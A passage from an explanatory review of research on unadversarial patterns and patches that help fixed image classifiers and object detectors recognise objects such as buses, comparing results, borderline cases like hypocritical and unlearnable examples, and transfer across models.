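| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 100 | 87.62 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 71.87 | 100 | 91.53 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 72.30 | 100 | 98.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.79 | 100 | 97.45 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.89 | 100 | 99.48 |

The lower scores in the last column probably come from the search method. A program allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, and small changes were enough to reach 100%. But the strong aid moved every pixel value by 0.1 at each step, which is too coarse to follow the gradient closely. Kim and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the large steps.

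None of these scores measures how well the models recognise images unaided, because Kim and colleagues gave the optimiser each image's true label. If the model mistook an otterhound for a Dandie Dinmont terrier, the program adjusted the pixels until the model answered "otterhound". If the label had been "toaster", the same program would have adjusted the pixels to make the model answer "toaster".

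A related experiment shows how little a score of 100% reveals about the model. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with 90% noisy labels. It classified 9.8% of clean test images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten categories. After small changes to the images that pushed its predictions towards the true labels, it scored 100%. A simple untrained network with random weights went from 8.56% to 99.56%. Neither network had learned to recognise the photographs, so the information must have come from the true labels.

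Kim and colleagues explain their result geometrically. An image with 150,528 pixel values is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Natural photographs occupy only a thin, curved sheet, called the image manifold. A classifier divides the whole space, including the parts that no photograph reaches, into one region for each category. An attack typically pushes an image off the sheet and across a boundary into the wrong region. The aid also pushes the image off the sheet, but keeps it in the correct region or moves it there. On this account, the region for "Persian cat" extends far beyond anything that looks like a cat, so the classifier can still give a ruined picture that label with high confidence.

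The evidence for this explanation is that the measured distance from the altered images to an approximation of the sheet grew as larger changes were allowed. This is a weak test, since enlarging almost any change would move a photograph further from other photographs. If the explanation is right, a pattern that helps a model doesn't have to look like the object to a person.

### One pattern for many images

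Kim and colleagues aided the model with changes tailored to each image, whereas a livery has to work in many images. They argue that it is harder to find a single change that helps a model across many images than one that misleads it.

Let $R_i$ be the set of changes after which the model classifies image $i$ correctly. For $n$ images, a perfect shared aid $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$\delta \in R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

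while a perfect shared attack only has to lie outside every one of these sets. Suppose there are 100 categories, and a large change sends each image into one of them at random. The chance that three images all land in their own correct categories is one in a million. The chance that all three land in wrong ones is 97%. An optimiser doesn't search at random, but the attacker has a far larger target.

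Kim and colleagues looked for shared aids on three sets of CIFAR-100 images: 1,000 that a model had classified correctly, 1,000 that it had misclassified, and the two sets combined. To make the search easier, they retrained the model on photographs altered using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. They kept each photograph's values along the first 500, 800 or 1,000 directions, replaced the next ten with strong random noise, and set the rest to zero. The noise points away from the sheet of natural images, so the model learns to ignore movement in those directions. This brings its boundaries closer to perpendicular to the sheet, so an image can move further off the sheet before crossing one.

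The retrained models did better than the original with shared aids, especially large aids. But Kim and colleagues tested each aid on the same images they had used to find it, so the result is little evidence of how the aids would work on new photographs. Retraining also doesn't fit the setting where the model is fixed, and a bus company cannot retrain the models in other people's cars.

The asymmetry matters less for object design than it first appears. Making no change is a perfect shared aid for images that the model already classifies correctly. The difficulty is correcting the model's errors on other images without causing new errors on these.

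The comparison also assumes an attacker who is happy with any error. One who wants every image labelled "toaster" has to bring them all inside a single region, which is as strict a demand as the designer's. The designer may even have the easier job. In adversarially trained models, whose training included attacked images, Tao and colleagues found that small changes towards the true label succeeded on many more of the misclassified images than changes towards a chosen label did. The gap was largest on datasets with 100 or 200 categories. Presumably the right answer was often a close runner-up. (They tailored these changes to each image, so the finding may not carry over to shared patterns.)

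Most importantly, the bus company only needs its pattern to work on buses, so the pattern always has to push pictures towards the same correct region, "bus". Kim and colleagues needed a single change to push pictures of cats towards "cat" and lorries towards "lorry".

### Patches and detectors

The geometry is different again for a patch. Kim and colleagues add the same amounts to every image, so every image moves the same distance in the same direction. A patch replaces pixels, so for an image $x$, a patch $p$ and its mask $m$ the shift is

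$$x' - x = m \cdot (p - x)$$

which depends on what was there before. White paintwork and a black window move by different amounts and end up the same colour. A patch therefore makes images more alike. In the extreme case where it covers the whole picture, every image becomes identical and gets the same label. A single patch could then be a perfect aid for buses, but it could never serve buses and cats together.

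The argument about overlapping sets has the same form here, with $R_i$ now the set of patches that leave image $i$ correctly classified. But for patches confined to one category, there is no obvious reason for the overlap to be small.

Patches have the disadvantage of hiding part of the object. Pestana and colleagues found that even a plain black, unoptimised patch on a computer model of a car changed the confidence of several classifiers. Covering useful features helps an attacker, but a designer has to make up for the loss before the patch brings any benefit, so its position on the object matters. Pestana and colleagues also consider helping harder than attacking, citing earlier work in which fooling a model by altering a three-dimensional scene was easier than making the model robust.

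Detectors give a stronger reason to expect that helping is harder than attacking. Si and colleagues point out that an attack can succeed by spoiling either the category or the box, whereas a helpful patch has to get both right. Suppose a detector names the bus correctly in 90% of pictures and draws a good enough box in 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent, so that it gets both right in 81% of pictures. A patch that makes the category perfect but doesn't change the boxes can raise this only to 90%, while an attack that ruins every box lowers it to zero without changing the category.

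This requirement is difficult but possible to meet. In the training curves that Si and colleagues show for people, the classification and box losses both fell below their values for the same images without patches.

### Borderline cases

The table compares an ordinary attack and an unadversarial pattern with five cases that are harder to place.

| Case | What the optimiser does | Who applies the pattern | Hidden? | Model's weights |
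|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that seeks any error | Raises the loss for the true label | Usually an outsider | Usually | Fixed |
| Unadversarial pattern | Lowers the loss for the true label | The object's owner | No need | Fixed |
| "Racer" patch on a coffee pot | Lowers the loss for a label that is false here | Whoever moves the patch | No need | Fixed |
| Hypocritical example, which makes a poor model look good in testing | Lowers the loss for the true label | Someone tampering with the test | Yes | Fixed |
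| Unlearnable example, which spoils training data | Lowers the loss for the true label | The owner of the data | Yes | Trained later on the altered data |
| Adversarial reprogramming, which gives a model a new task | Lowers the loss for a label with a new meaning | A user of the model | Optional | Fixed |
| Game decoy, which attracts cheating software | Lowers the loss for a false label | The game's developer | Small and brief | Fixed |

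#### A patch on the wrong object

Salman and colleagues printed one patch for a toy racing car and another for a coffee pot, and taped each to its own object. If someone moved the "racer" patch to the coffee pot, the same pixels would promote a false label.

They tested this digitally on CIFAR-10, but not with the printed patches. They pasted patches onto photographs from other categories, and a ResNet-50 classifier predicted the photograph's category 60.3% of the time, the patch's category 31.2%, and some other category 8.5%. When the photograph and patch were from the same category, the classifier was right 98.93% of the time.

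Salman and colleagues take this as reassurance that the model still uses the rest of the picture. That reassurance is fairly weak for anything safety-critical, since a misplaced patch determined the answer in almost a third of cases. The test also used tiny photographs in only ten categories, so the rate could be quite different for a real coffee pot.

They attribute the contrast with attack patches, which almost always determine the model's prediction, to the training pictures. Their program pastes the "racer" patch only onto pictures of racing cars, so the patch never has to overcome evidence for anything else. An attacker trains the patch on every kind of background. The sign, the loss and the promoted label can be identical in both cases, so someone who wanted a dominant "racer" patch would only need a wider choice of photographs. A designer worried about misuse could add correctly labelled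 pictures of other objects wearing the patch to the training set, though this might reduce the benefit on racing cars.

#### Hypocritical examples

Tao and colleagues use the term "hypocritical example" for an image that a model got wrong until someone secretly altered it to make the model get it right. Like an unadversarial pattern, the alteration promotes the true label and lowers the loss. It does harm when engineers test a model on new images before using it, because a bad model can pass if someone has doctored those images.

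They give the example of self-driving cars that have to pass a test on designated routes in Beijing before getting a permit. Someone posing as a road cleaner could subtly alter the stop signs along the route. The car would recognise those signs and might then miss ordinary ones elsewhere.

The effect appeared in more than one model and dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, a ResNet-18 trained on random labels correctly classified 0.48% of clean images and 99.99% of altered ones. Every change stayed within 8 of 255 brightness levels, a smaller limit than Kim and colleagues used.

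Adversarial training reduces the problem without removing it. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on clean images and $h$ its accuracy on the altered ones, the share of its mistakes that the alterations conceal is

$$\frac{h - a}{1 - a}$$

The alterations raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on good CIFAR-10 data from 94.38% to 100%, concealing every mistake. With standard adversarial training, they raised it from 84.08% to 96.92%, still concealing about 81% of the mistakes. TRADES, a variant that trains the model to give similar answers to an image and to slightly altered copies of it, lowered that share to about 75%. Tao and colleagues also designed a method specifically against hypocritical examples. It gave a better trade-off than TRADES, but stronger protection still meant more errors on clean images.

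A helpful livery differs from this case because it still helps when people rely on the model. Tao and colleagues suggest looking for a "true friend" that consistently helps a weak model in use, and cite work by Salman and colleagues and Pestana and colleagues as examples. An honest company could still create the same problem by accident. If every bus on a test track carries the pattern but only half the buses on the road do, the test will overstate how well the car detects buses.

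#### Unlearnable examples

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to stop companies from training models on people's photographs without permission. Before posting a picture online, the owner adds faint noise that lowers the loss for the correct label. A model trained on such pictures learns almost nothing useful from them.

A model's weights change during training in response to its errors, so a picture causes almost no change if the noise has already brought the loss on it close to zero. To make the noise, Huang and colleagues train a stand-in model for a few steps, adjust the noise to lower the model's loss, and repeat until the model's error rate is very low. The noise update is the same signed gradient step that a designer would use, clipped to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

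A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures classified 94.77% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 19.93% when each training picture had its own noise that lowered the loss, as aiding a model does. Noise that raised the loss, as an attack does, did little damage when each picture had its own, and the model still learned.

Protection can fail if whoever collects the pictures uses adversarial training. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), attacked versions of the protected pictures still have a high loss, so the model can still learn from them. The paper proposes noise that also lowers the loss under adversarial training.

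Huang and colleagues also tried a single noise pattern for each category. These patterns became shortcuts, because the model could reduce its training error by learning them and ignoring the objects. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 16.42%. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.68% to 2.70%.

This version resembles a bus livery, which also puts one loss-lowering pattern on every object in a category. The livery doesn't harm a fixed model, but photographs of the buses may end up in the training data for the next one. If every bus in that data had the pattern, the new model might learn the pattern and fail to recognise plain buses. The figures above come from datasets in which every picture had noise, so a mixture of plain and patterned buses would probably do much less harm. A company could check by including both kinds of bus in the test set.

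#### Adversarial reprogramming

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made image classifiers perform tasks they weren't trained for by surrounding each input with a fixed pattern. In their simplest test, the input was a 36 by 36 pixel picture containing between one and ten white squares. They placed it at the centre of a 299 by 299 pixel image, filled the rest with the pattern, and gave ten ImageNet categories new meanings, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

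The program looks for numbers $W$ that minimise

$$-\log P\left(h(y) \mid X + \tanh(W \odot M)\right) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

Here $X$ is the small picture in an otherwise blank image, $y$ is the right answer to the new task, and $h(y)$ is the ImageNet category that stands for it. The mask $M$ keeps the pattern out of the centre, and the function tanh keeps the pixel values within range. The first term is the usual loss, and the last term discourages overfitting. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) distinguishes this method from ordinary attacks by its aim, which is high accuracy on the new task.

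Six ImageNet classifiers counted the squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy. With other patterns, they identified handwritten digits with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy and CIFAR-10 photographs with 58.6% to 69.1% accuracy. Adversarial training barely changed digit accuracy in the one model that Elsayed and colleagues checked. When the networks had random weights instead of trained ones, five of the six scored at most 45% on digits, though the sixth reached 93%.

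A linear model could not be reprogrammed this way. Its score is one weighted sum over the input picture plus another over the pattern, so the pattern adds the same amount whatever the picture shows. The pattern can make one answer more likely for every picture, but it cannot change how the model processes them. Reprogramming therefore depends on interactions between the pattern and the picture, which the three-pixel example of a helpful patch did not have.

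Whether "white shark" is a correct label for three squares depends on who decides what the labels mean. It is correct for the person running the pattern, but the model's owner may regard this use of the model as theft of computing time, one of the risks that Elsayed and colleagues list.

A single frame also led the model to the correct answer for ten kinds of picture, each with a different answer. This is evidence against the idea that one shared aid can rarely serve many categories. However, the frame's design was unusually unconstrained, since it filled more than 98% of the image and could be any colour.

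#### Decoys for cheating software

*Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* describes small decoy patches that a cheater's aiming software misidentifies as players. The game shows each patch for a tenth of a second at a random place on the screen. If the software also fires automatically, it will shoot at the patch, and after several such shots the game's server can infer that the player is cheating. If the software only aims, the game can show so many decoys that the cursor keeps jumping about.

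The decoy's effect on the model is that of an attack, because it makes the detector report a false label. But the developer who places the decoy has every right to control the screen, and the person running the detector is the one breaking the rules.

The tests used a purpose-built game and a YOLO11m detector. Decoys of 10 by 10 pixels scored 57.1%, those of 15 by 15 scored 93.4%, and larger ones scored 97 to 99%. These are F1-scores, which combine the share of decoys detected with the share of detections that were really decoys. The sizes are measured in the detector's 640 by 640 pixel input, so the decoys are three times as wide on an ordinary 1920 by 1080 screen. The largest decoys, at 30 by 30, also scored about 92% and 90% on two newer YOLO models that were not used to make them, while the smallest scored only 21% and 46%.

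For the commercial game Fortnite, the optimiser produced no patch smaller than 25 by 25 pixels that reached the required confidence of 75%. On game images not used in the optimisation, 30 by 30 pixel patches triggered a confident, well-placed detection 89.3% of the time on average. In one example, raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 made it miss the real opponent but still report the decoy.

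The decoy's developers first planned to put the patches on objects inside the game world. Early trials gave very inconsistent results because perspective, lighting, distance and image compression all altered the patches before they reached the detector. The developers switched to drawing the decoy directly on the screen, where its pixels stay exactly as optimised. A bus company can't do this because its design has to go on a physical object.

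## Tests on photographs with digitally added patches

A bus company can first test a pattern without printing it, by pasting it into bus photographs that the optimiser never used and counting how many the model now gets right. Salman and colleagues tested classifiers this way, and Si and colleagues tested detectors. In both cases, the program used each object's correct label to choose which patch to paste in, so a model could score well by recognising only the patch.

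### Classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues used ResNet classifiers already trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and kept their weights fixed. They made one patch for each category, 1,000 in all for ImageNet, and pasted the matching patch into every validation photograph at a random position, size and angle. They had made the patches from training photographs, so the scores measure how well the patches work on new pictures.

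For the tests under corruption, the researchers pasted in the patch first and then corrupted the whole picture, so that fog or blur degraded the patch too. The published ImageNet-C pictures are already corrupted, so a patch pasted onto them would have stayed clean. They therefore rewrote all 15 corruptions as faster code and checked that model accuracy stayed within 1% of its level under the originals. Apart from routine image variations, neither the model nor the patch was trained on these corruptions.

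A patch covering about 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3% on clean photographs and by an average of 31.7 percentage points on corrupted ones. Salman and colleagues reported both figures in their 2020 preprint and in the final NeurIPS version.

However, the 26.3% gain on clean photographs cannot be in percentage points if the classifier was a ResNet-50, as the main text says. A standard ResNet-50 already gets about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs right, so adding 26.3 points would take it past 100%. The figure may come from the smaller ResNet-18, which starts at about 70% and is the model named on the detailed ImageNet charts in the appendix, or it may be a relative increase on the ResNet-50's 76%. Either way, accuracy with a patch would be about 96%, which means the patch removed roughly 85% of the errors.

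A model makes more errors on corrupted photographs, so its accuracy has more room to rise, and the larger gain there does not mean that the patches worked better. For example, if a model classified 35% of the corrupted photographs correctly without patches, a gain of 31.7 points would bring it to about 67% and remove only about half of its errors.

Salman and colleagues tested ImageNet patches 25, 50, 100 and 150 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels wide, covering about 1, 5, 20 and 45% of the picture. Accuracy rose with each increase in size, on both clean and corrupted photographs. On CIFAR-10, they tested six widths from 3 to 20 pixels on pictures 32 pixels wide, and again report that patches helped under every corruption. A current model would have less to gain on clean photographs. The model in *DINOv3* misclassifies 11.6% of them, so a patch could add at most 11.6 points to its accuracy.

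### Alternatives to an optimised patch

These gains don't show that optimising the patches was worth the effort, because any patch that depends on the correct label might help. Salman and colleagues compared their patches with four simpler ones. They plotted the results without stating margins, so the comparisons are better evidence of which method works best than of how much better it is.

Salman and colleagues regard one of the four comparisons as the most relevant. For each category, they found the training photograph on which the classifier had the lowest loss and used a shrunken copy as the patch. A photograph of a tiger would then contain a second, smaller and very typical tiger. They used this comparison to check that optimisation does more than add a second picture of the object. If the shrunken photograph had worked as well as the optimised pattern, a designer could skip the optimisation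 and print a good photograph.

The check could have been stricter. The researchers chose each photograph for its low loss at full size, but then pasted it in at a fraction of that size and at a random angle. The tiger photograph with the lowest loss at full size may not have the lowest loss at 50 pixels. A better comparison would use the photograph with the lowest average loss after shrinking, turning and pasting, because the optimised patches were trained for those conditions. Finding it would take more computing but no new method.

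They also tried a random training photograph from the correct category as the patch, which did worse than the lowest-loss photograph on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

For the third alternative, Salman and colleagues gave each category a fixed square of random noise and trained a new classifier on photographs carrying these squares. This was an advantage over the optimised patches, which were fitted to a model that had not been trained on them. The retrained classifiers still did consistently worse than the optimised patches under every corruption, probably in part because blur and pixelation destroy the fine detail that makes up random noise, and the classifiers were not trained to cope with that. Smoother patterns, or training with some blur, might have narrowed the gap. The result counts against this way of designing a model and its objects together, but a factory that controls both could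 do much better than random noise.

The last comparison was with QR codes, square printed codes that ordinary software can decode. The codes did far worse than the optimised patches. Salman and colleagues made one for each ImageNet category, pasted the code for the correct label onto each picture, and then damaged the picture. They read the codes with a program called Pyzbar, which had worked better than the alternative they tried. They left out CIFAR-10 because its pictures are too small for a readable code.

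#### Is the QR comparison fair?

The QR codes had the same label information as the patches and suffered the same corruptions. But they need a decoder, which a bus company, for example, cannot install in other people's cars. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement breaks the rule of the fixed-model setting, and they include the codes only for context.

For a drone operator who can install one, the test is too hard on the codes. It counts every unread code as a failure, although the operator would still have the classifier. If the decoder reads a share $q$ of the codes and the classifier alone is right in a share $a$ of pictures, then a system that tries the code first and otherwise asks the classifier is right in a share

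$$q + (1 - q)\,a$$

assuming that the two fail independently. With $a$ at 70%, the decoder would have to read about 87% of the codes to match the 96% that the optimised patch reached on clean photographs. In the made-up corruption example above, where the patch raised accuracy from 35% to 67%, reading about half of the codes would be enough. The real requirement would be somewhat higher, because thick fog hides the code and the object together.

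Salman and colleagues object that a system based on codes fails entirely when something covers the code, while a patched object remains recognisable without its patch. This is true of the system they tested, but not of one that falls back on a classifier when it cannot read the code.

QR codes are also a poor choice for this job. Telling 1,000 categories apart takes only 10 bits, but the smallest QR code has 21 cells on each side. In a patch 50 pixels wide, each cell is at most 2.4 pixels across, so even mild blur merges it with its neighbours. A code with 10 cells on each side could hold the 10 bits, with room for error checking, and its cells would be about twice as wide. Salman and colleagues therefore show that their patches beat one unsuitable code read by one general-purpose program, and a marker designed for robots would have been a stronger baseline.

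### Detectors on COCO

Classifier tests don't require the model to find the object. Si and colleagues tested patches on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. They used two detectors with fixed weights: Faster R-CNN and SSD, an early design that processes the picture in one pass. They chose seven categories because real examples would be easy to find for later tests: bus, person, bottle, cup, bowl, laptop and chair.

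Si, Li and colleagues report in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance Supplementary Material* that each patch began as a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which they resized to half the shorter side of an object's true box. They removed boxes with sides under 12 pixels from both patched and unpatched pictures, because a patch cannot shrink that far and keep its pattern. The comparison therefore remains fair, but the results leave out the most distant objects.

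#### The metric

Their main score is average precision. For buses, it is calculated from all the boxes that the detector labels "bus", ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real buses found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A detector scores 100 if every real bus appears in the list before the first incorrect box.

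The score depends on how closely a box has to match the true one. Mahin and colleagues required the overlap to be at least half the total area that the two boxes cover. COCO's main score averages the results at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For example, a box of the right size that is a tenth of its width too far left has an overlap of 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 0.82, so it counts as correct at seven of the ten thresholds. A patch can raise the score by helping the detector find more objects, draw more accurate boxes or rank real objects above false alarms.

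#### Results under frost

Under moderate artificial frost, a patch trained on frosted pictures raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 14.0 to 22.0, while a patch trained only on clear pictures raised it from 14.3 to 17.8. Recall, averaged over the same ten thresholds, rose from 27.0 to 41.1 with the frost-trained patch and from 26.6 to 37.9 with the patch trained on clear pictures. The table gives average precision by category, with and without a patch.

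| Category | Frost, patch trained with frost | Frost, patch trained on clear pictures | Fog, patch trained on clear pictures | Altered contrast, patch trained on clear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 17.5 → 26.4 | 19.7 → 19.8 | 29.8 → 38.6 | 28.9 → 38.6 |
| Person | 33.4 → 39.5 | 26.2 → 33.5 | 36.2 → 44.1 | 39.8 → 46.0 |
| Bottle | 10.4 → 21.1 | 13.0 → 16.6 | unclear | 25.2 → 25.9 |
| Cup | 12.8 → 13.8 | 16.2 → 17.5 | unclear | unclear |
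| Bowl | 9.9 → 14.9 | 7.9 → 10.0 | 10.2 → 16.1 | 7.8 → 14.4 |
| Laptop | 9.8 → 25.3 | 12.9 → 14.7 | 20.1 → 31.2 | 20.3 → 29.7 |
| Chair | 4.3 → 13.0 | 4.0 → 12.3 | 6.5 → 15.2 | 6.7 → 15.7 |

Training with frost seems to have more than doubled the gain, but the two frost columns are not strictly comparable. Their starting scores should be nearly the same, since both come from frosted pictures without patches. The averages agree, but the score for people is 33.4 in one column and 26.2 in the other. Although frost is partly random, that is a large difference for a big collection of photographs, so the two experiments may have used different pictures or settings.

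Buses benefited least from a patch trained on clear pictures. Recall under frost rose from 43.1 to 53.8, but the score rose by only 0.1, and average precision at the 0.5 overlap threshold fell from 28.5 to 26.8. The detector found more of the buses, but presumably it also produced more false alarms or ranked them too high. Training the patch with frost raised the score by 8.9 points, so that would be the better choice for buses in a cold country.

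The absolute scores stayed low, particularly for small objects. With frost-trained patches, the average rose from 0.6 to about 2.2 for small objects and from 26.8 to 35.9 for large ones. A patch on a small object covers few pixels, and frost can hide all of them.

#### Other corruptions and a second detector

Patches trained on clear pictures helped Faster R-CNN more in fog than in frost. For the five categories with usable figures in both, the average rose from 20.6 to 29.0 in fog and from 14.1 to 18.1 in frost. Changing the contrast gave almost the same result as fog. Frost probably harms a patch more because it covers parts of the picture with opaque crystals, whereas fog mostly makes the colours paler.

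The gains for SSD were smaller. Frost-trained patches raised its seven-category average from 14.6 to 18.4. In fog, patches trained on clear pictures raised it from 20.1 to 22.6, though buses gained only 1.1 points. Some objects are hard for SSD to detect even with a patch, such as bottles in fog, which scored 6.9.

Some of the printed figures must be wrong. In the Faster R-CNN results, the rows for cups in fog, altered contrast and altered brightness repeat those for people almost exactly. The SSD rows for buses and people under frost largely match those for brightness. For bottles in fog, the printed score falls from 24.4 to 20.1 with a patch, but the same row gives 40.0 at an overlap threshold of 0.75. The score at each of the five looser thresholds should be at least as high, so the average over all ten thresholds should be at least 24.0. These look like copying mistakes, and they don't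 affect the main frost averages, which match the category figures, but they are a good reason to ignore differences of about a point.

Si and colleagues tested all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with a simpler measure, the share of objects for which the detector draws a well-placed box with confidence above 0.5. Patches trained on clear pictures raised this share for both detectors under most of the corruptions. Because the measure ignores false alarms, a patch that made the detector more confident about everything would also raise it, and more easily than it would raise average precision.

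When Si and colleagues also shifted, turned and stretched the whole patched picture, the patches' advantage grew, although they had not trained the patches for these changes. The patches still helped when only some of the objects in a scene carried one, and when the program placed them at random inside the true box instead of at its centre. The random placement matters in practice because few people would wear a patch at the exact centre of the outline a camera sees.

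### Recognising the object or reading a label

The main objection to all these tests is that the program chose each patch according to the photograph's true label. A "tiger" patch went only onto photographs of tigers, so the patch alone could give the model the right answer. A model that ignored the objects and identified every patch correctly would score 100%. Tao and colleagues' untrained network reached almost perfect accuracy in much this way. A higher score with patches is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model recognises the objects better.

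Some of the results fit this explanation well. Accuracy kept rising until the patch, placed at random, filled 45% of the picture. If the model needed to see the tiger, a patch that large should have lowered accuracy by covering the animal. In a blog post about the work, Salman and colleagues compare the patterns to fingerprints, each associated with one class of object.

Detector patches may also reveal the object's size and position. When a patch sits at the centre of the true box and is half as wide as the box's shorter side, a detector that finds the patch can infer much of the box, and for a square object it could infer all of it. Random placement weakens this clue, and the patches still helped, but their size still depended on the true box. A real sticker on the back of a bus has a fixed physical size. When the bus turns, the sticker looks narrower and the outline of the bus gets wider,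 so the sticker's size is no longer a reliable guide to the size of the box.

The best evidence that models don't rely on the patch alone comes from the test with mismatched patches on CIFAR-10, in which the classifier's prediction matched the photograph about twice as often as the patch. But Salman and colleagues report this test only for clear photographs, which are easy for the classifier to label correctly. The patches are meant for pictures in which the object is hard to recognise, so the photograph gives the model less evidence against the patch's label. The results could be quite different in fog, although fog would also weaken the patch.

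#### Why a designer may not mind

A designer can reasonably reply to this objection that the pattern is meant to supply a true label, since the bus company knows that its buses are buses. If a car brakes because its model identified the bus by the pattern on the bodywork rather than by the wheels and windows, the passengers are just as safe. People rely on labels too, as when a driver reads the word "ambulance" on a van.

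This reply justifies using the patches, but not every conclusion drawn from the scores. A ResNet that classifies 67% of corrupted pictures correctly with patches is not as robust as one that scores 67% without them, because the patches help it identify the class. Patch results therefore do not belong in a ranking of models on ImageNet-C. They measure only how reliably a fixed model recognises an object that carries the right pattern.

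The difference also matters in practice, because a model that only treats the livery as a label may report a bus when the livery appears on a poster or on a scrapped door by the roadside. The decoys for cheating software work with no object behind them, although their designers optimised them for that. If the pattern works by bringing out the features of a real bus, a loose door should be much less likely to cause a false report.

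#### A control that would separate the two

An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by adding the optimised patch to pictures of buses and to pictures of the same streets without a bus, then repeating both tests with a plain patch of the same size. The plain patch is needed because any patch hides part of the scene.

Let $s$ be the model's average score for "bus" in one of these sets, taken as the logarithm of the odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to "bus". Probabilities themselves are less suitable, because a bus that already scores 0.95 has almost no room to improve. The quantity to compute is

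$$D = \left[s(\text{bus, optimised}) - s(\text{bus, plain})\right] - \left[s(\text{no bus, optimised}) - s(\text{no bus, plain})\right]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of the pattern on a real bus, and the second is its effect on an empty street. If $D$ is close to zero and both brackets are large, the pattern adds about the same evidence wherever it appears, and the model is responding to it as a label. This happened in the three-pixel example, where the best pattern added 1.6 to the score regardless of the object's own score. If the first bracket is large and the second is near zero, the pattern works only together with the bus.

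Neither Salman and colleagues nor Si and colleagues report a test of patches on scenes without the object. Such a test would be easy to run, since it needs only the finished patches and some empty backgrounds. For a detector, the experimenter would also count the "bus" boxes that appear on the empty streets. The bus company should repeat the whole test in fog and frost, pasting in the patch before adding these effects, because those conditions leave the model with the least information about the real bus.

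## Tests on models the pattern was not made for

Cars from several companies will photograph the same bus, and each company may use a different model. Companies also update their models, while a livery may stay on a bus for years. A pattern for the road therefore has to work on unseen models, meaning models that played no part in making it. Pestana and colleagues hope a carmaker could redesign its cars in this way to help every other company's software recognise them. Si and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian in a patterned raincoat, who needs every company's cars to detect them.

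Few researchers have tested this. When they made a pattern with only one model, it usually helped other models little or made them worse.

### Patches made for one classifier

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) made the fullest comparison, in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*. They used CIFAR-10 photographs and four classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3. For each classifier, they made one set of "standard" patches with code released by Salman and colleagues, and one set of "defensive" patches with their own method. A defensive patch is a frame around the object that takes up a fifth of the picture. They tested each set of patches on all four classifiers.

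The table gives the percentage of uncorrupted photographs that each classifier got right, with the standard patch first and the defensive patch second.

| Patch made for | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ShuffleNet-V2 | Tested on MobileNet-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 92.67 | 94.65 | 92.33 | 93.65 |
| VGG-16 | 99.60 / 99.98 | 81.07 / 84.03 | 66.32 / 69.85 | 69.58 / 77.64 |
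| ResNet-50 | 64.21 / 72.44 | 99.23 / 99.93 | 77.35 / 83.37 | 67.92 / 78.45 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 56.12 / 62.30 | 87.79 / 89.57 | 99.56 / 99.96 | 69.48 / 76.41 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 68.57 / 71.16 | 84.45 / 86.13 | 71.76 / 74.51 | 99.93 / 99.99 |

Every patch raised accuracy to nearly 100% on the model it was made for and lowered it on every other model. The standard patch for ResNet-50 cut VGG-16's accuracy from 92.67% to 64.21%, so VGG-16 made nearly five times as many errors. The defensive patch lowered VGG-16's accuracy less, to 72.44%.

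On corrupted photographs, the four classifiers averaged about 52% accuracy without a patch. With patches made for a different model, they averaged 37% using standard patches and 44% using defensive ones. Wang and colleagues also added two digital attacks, a simulated laser beam and an adversarial patch. Each method has 48 cross-model scores across the four conditions. Standard patches scored below the no-patch level in all 48, and defensive patches did so in 46. In the other two, defensive patches raised accuracy by 2.6 and 1.3 points. The 2.6-point gain is doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports a score 2 points lower for what appears to be the same test.

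Wang and colleagues describe their patches as more transferable, and they do transfer better than the standard patches. On corrupted photographs, they report an average improvement of 10.51 points over the standard patch for patches made with ResNet-50. That average includes the score on ResNet-50 itself, and it doesn't measure the improvement over a photograph with no patch.

The three-pixel example shows how a pattern that helps one model can harm another. If the second set of weights belongs to another model instead of another position, the pattern made for the first model lowers the second model's confidence from 0.27 to 0.12. Some of the damage in the table may come just from covering part of a very small picture, but the paper reports no test with a plain frame.

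A bus company might still come out ahead if enough cars used the right model. Suppose a patch adds $g$ percentage points on its own model and costs an average of $\ell$ points on the others. It raises average accuracy only if the share $s$ of cars with its own model satisfies

$$s > \frac{\ell}{g + \ell}$$

For the ResNet-50 patches, the break-even shares are:

| | Uncorrupted photographs | Corrupted photographs |
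|---|---|---|
| Standard patch | 83% | 35% |
| Defensive patch | 74% | 11% |

So the case for a single-model patch is much stronger in bad conditions than in good ones. These figures come from tiny photographs, so they are not estimates for real buses. An average is also a weak basis for a safety decision, because a single car that fails to detect a pedestrian can hit them.

### How the defensive patches work

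Wang and colleagues wanted patches that draw on features which different models share. Their method has two stages.

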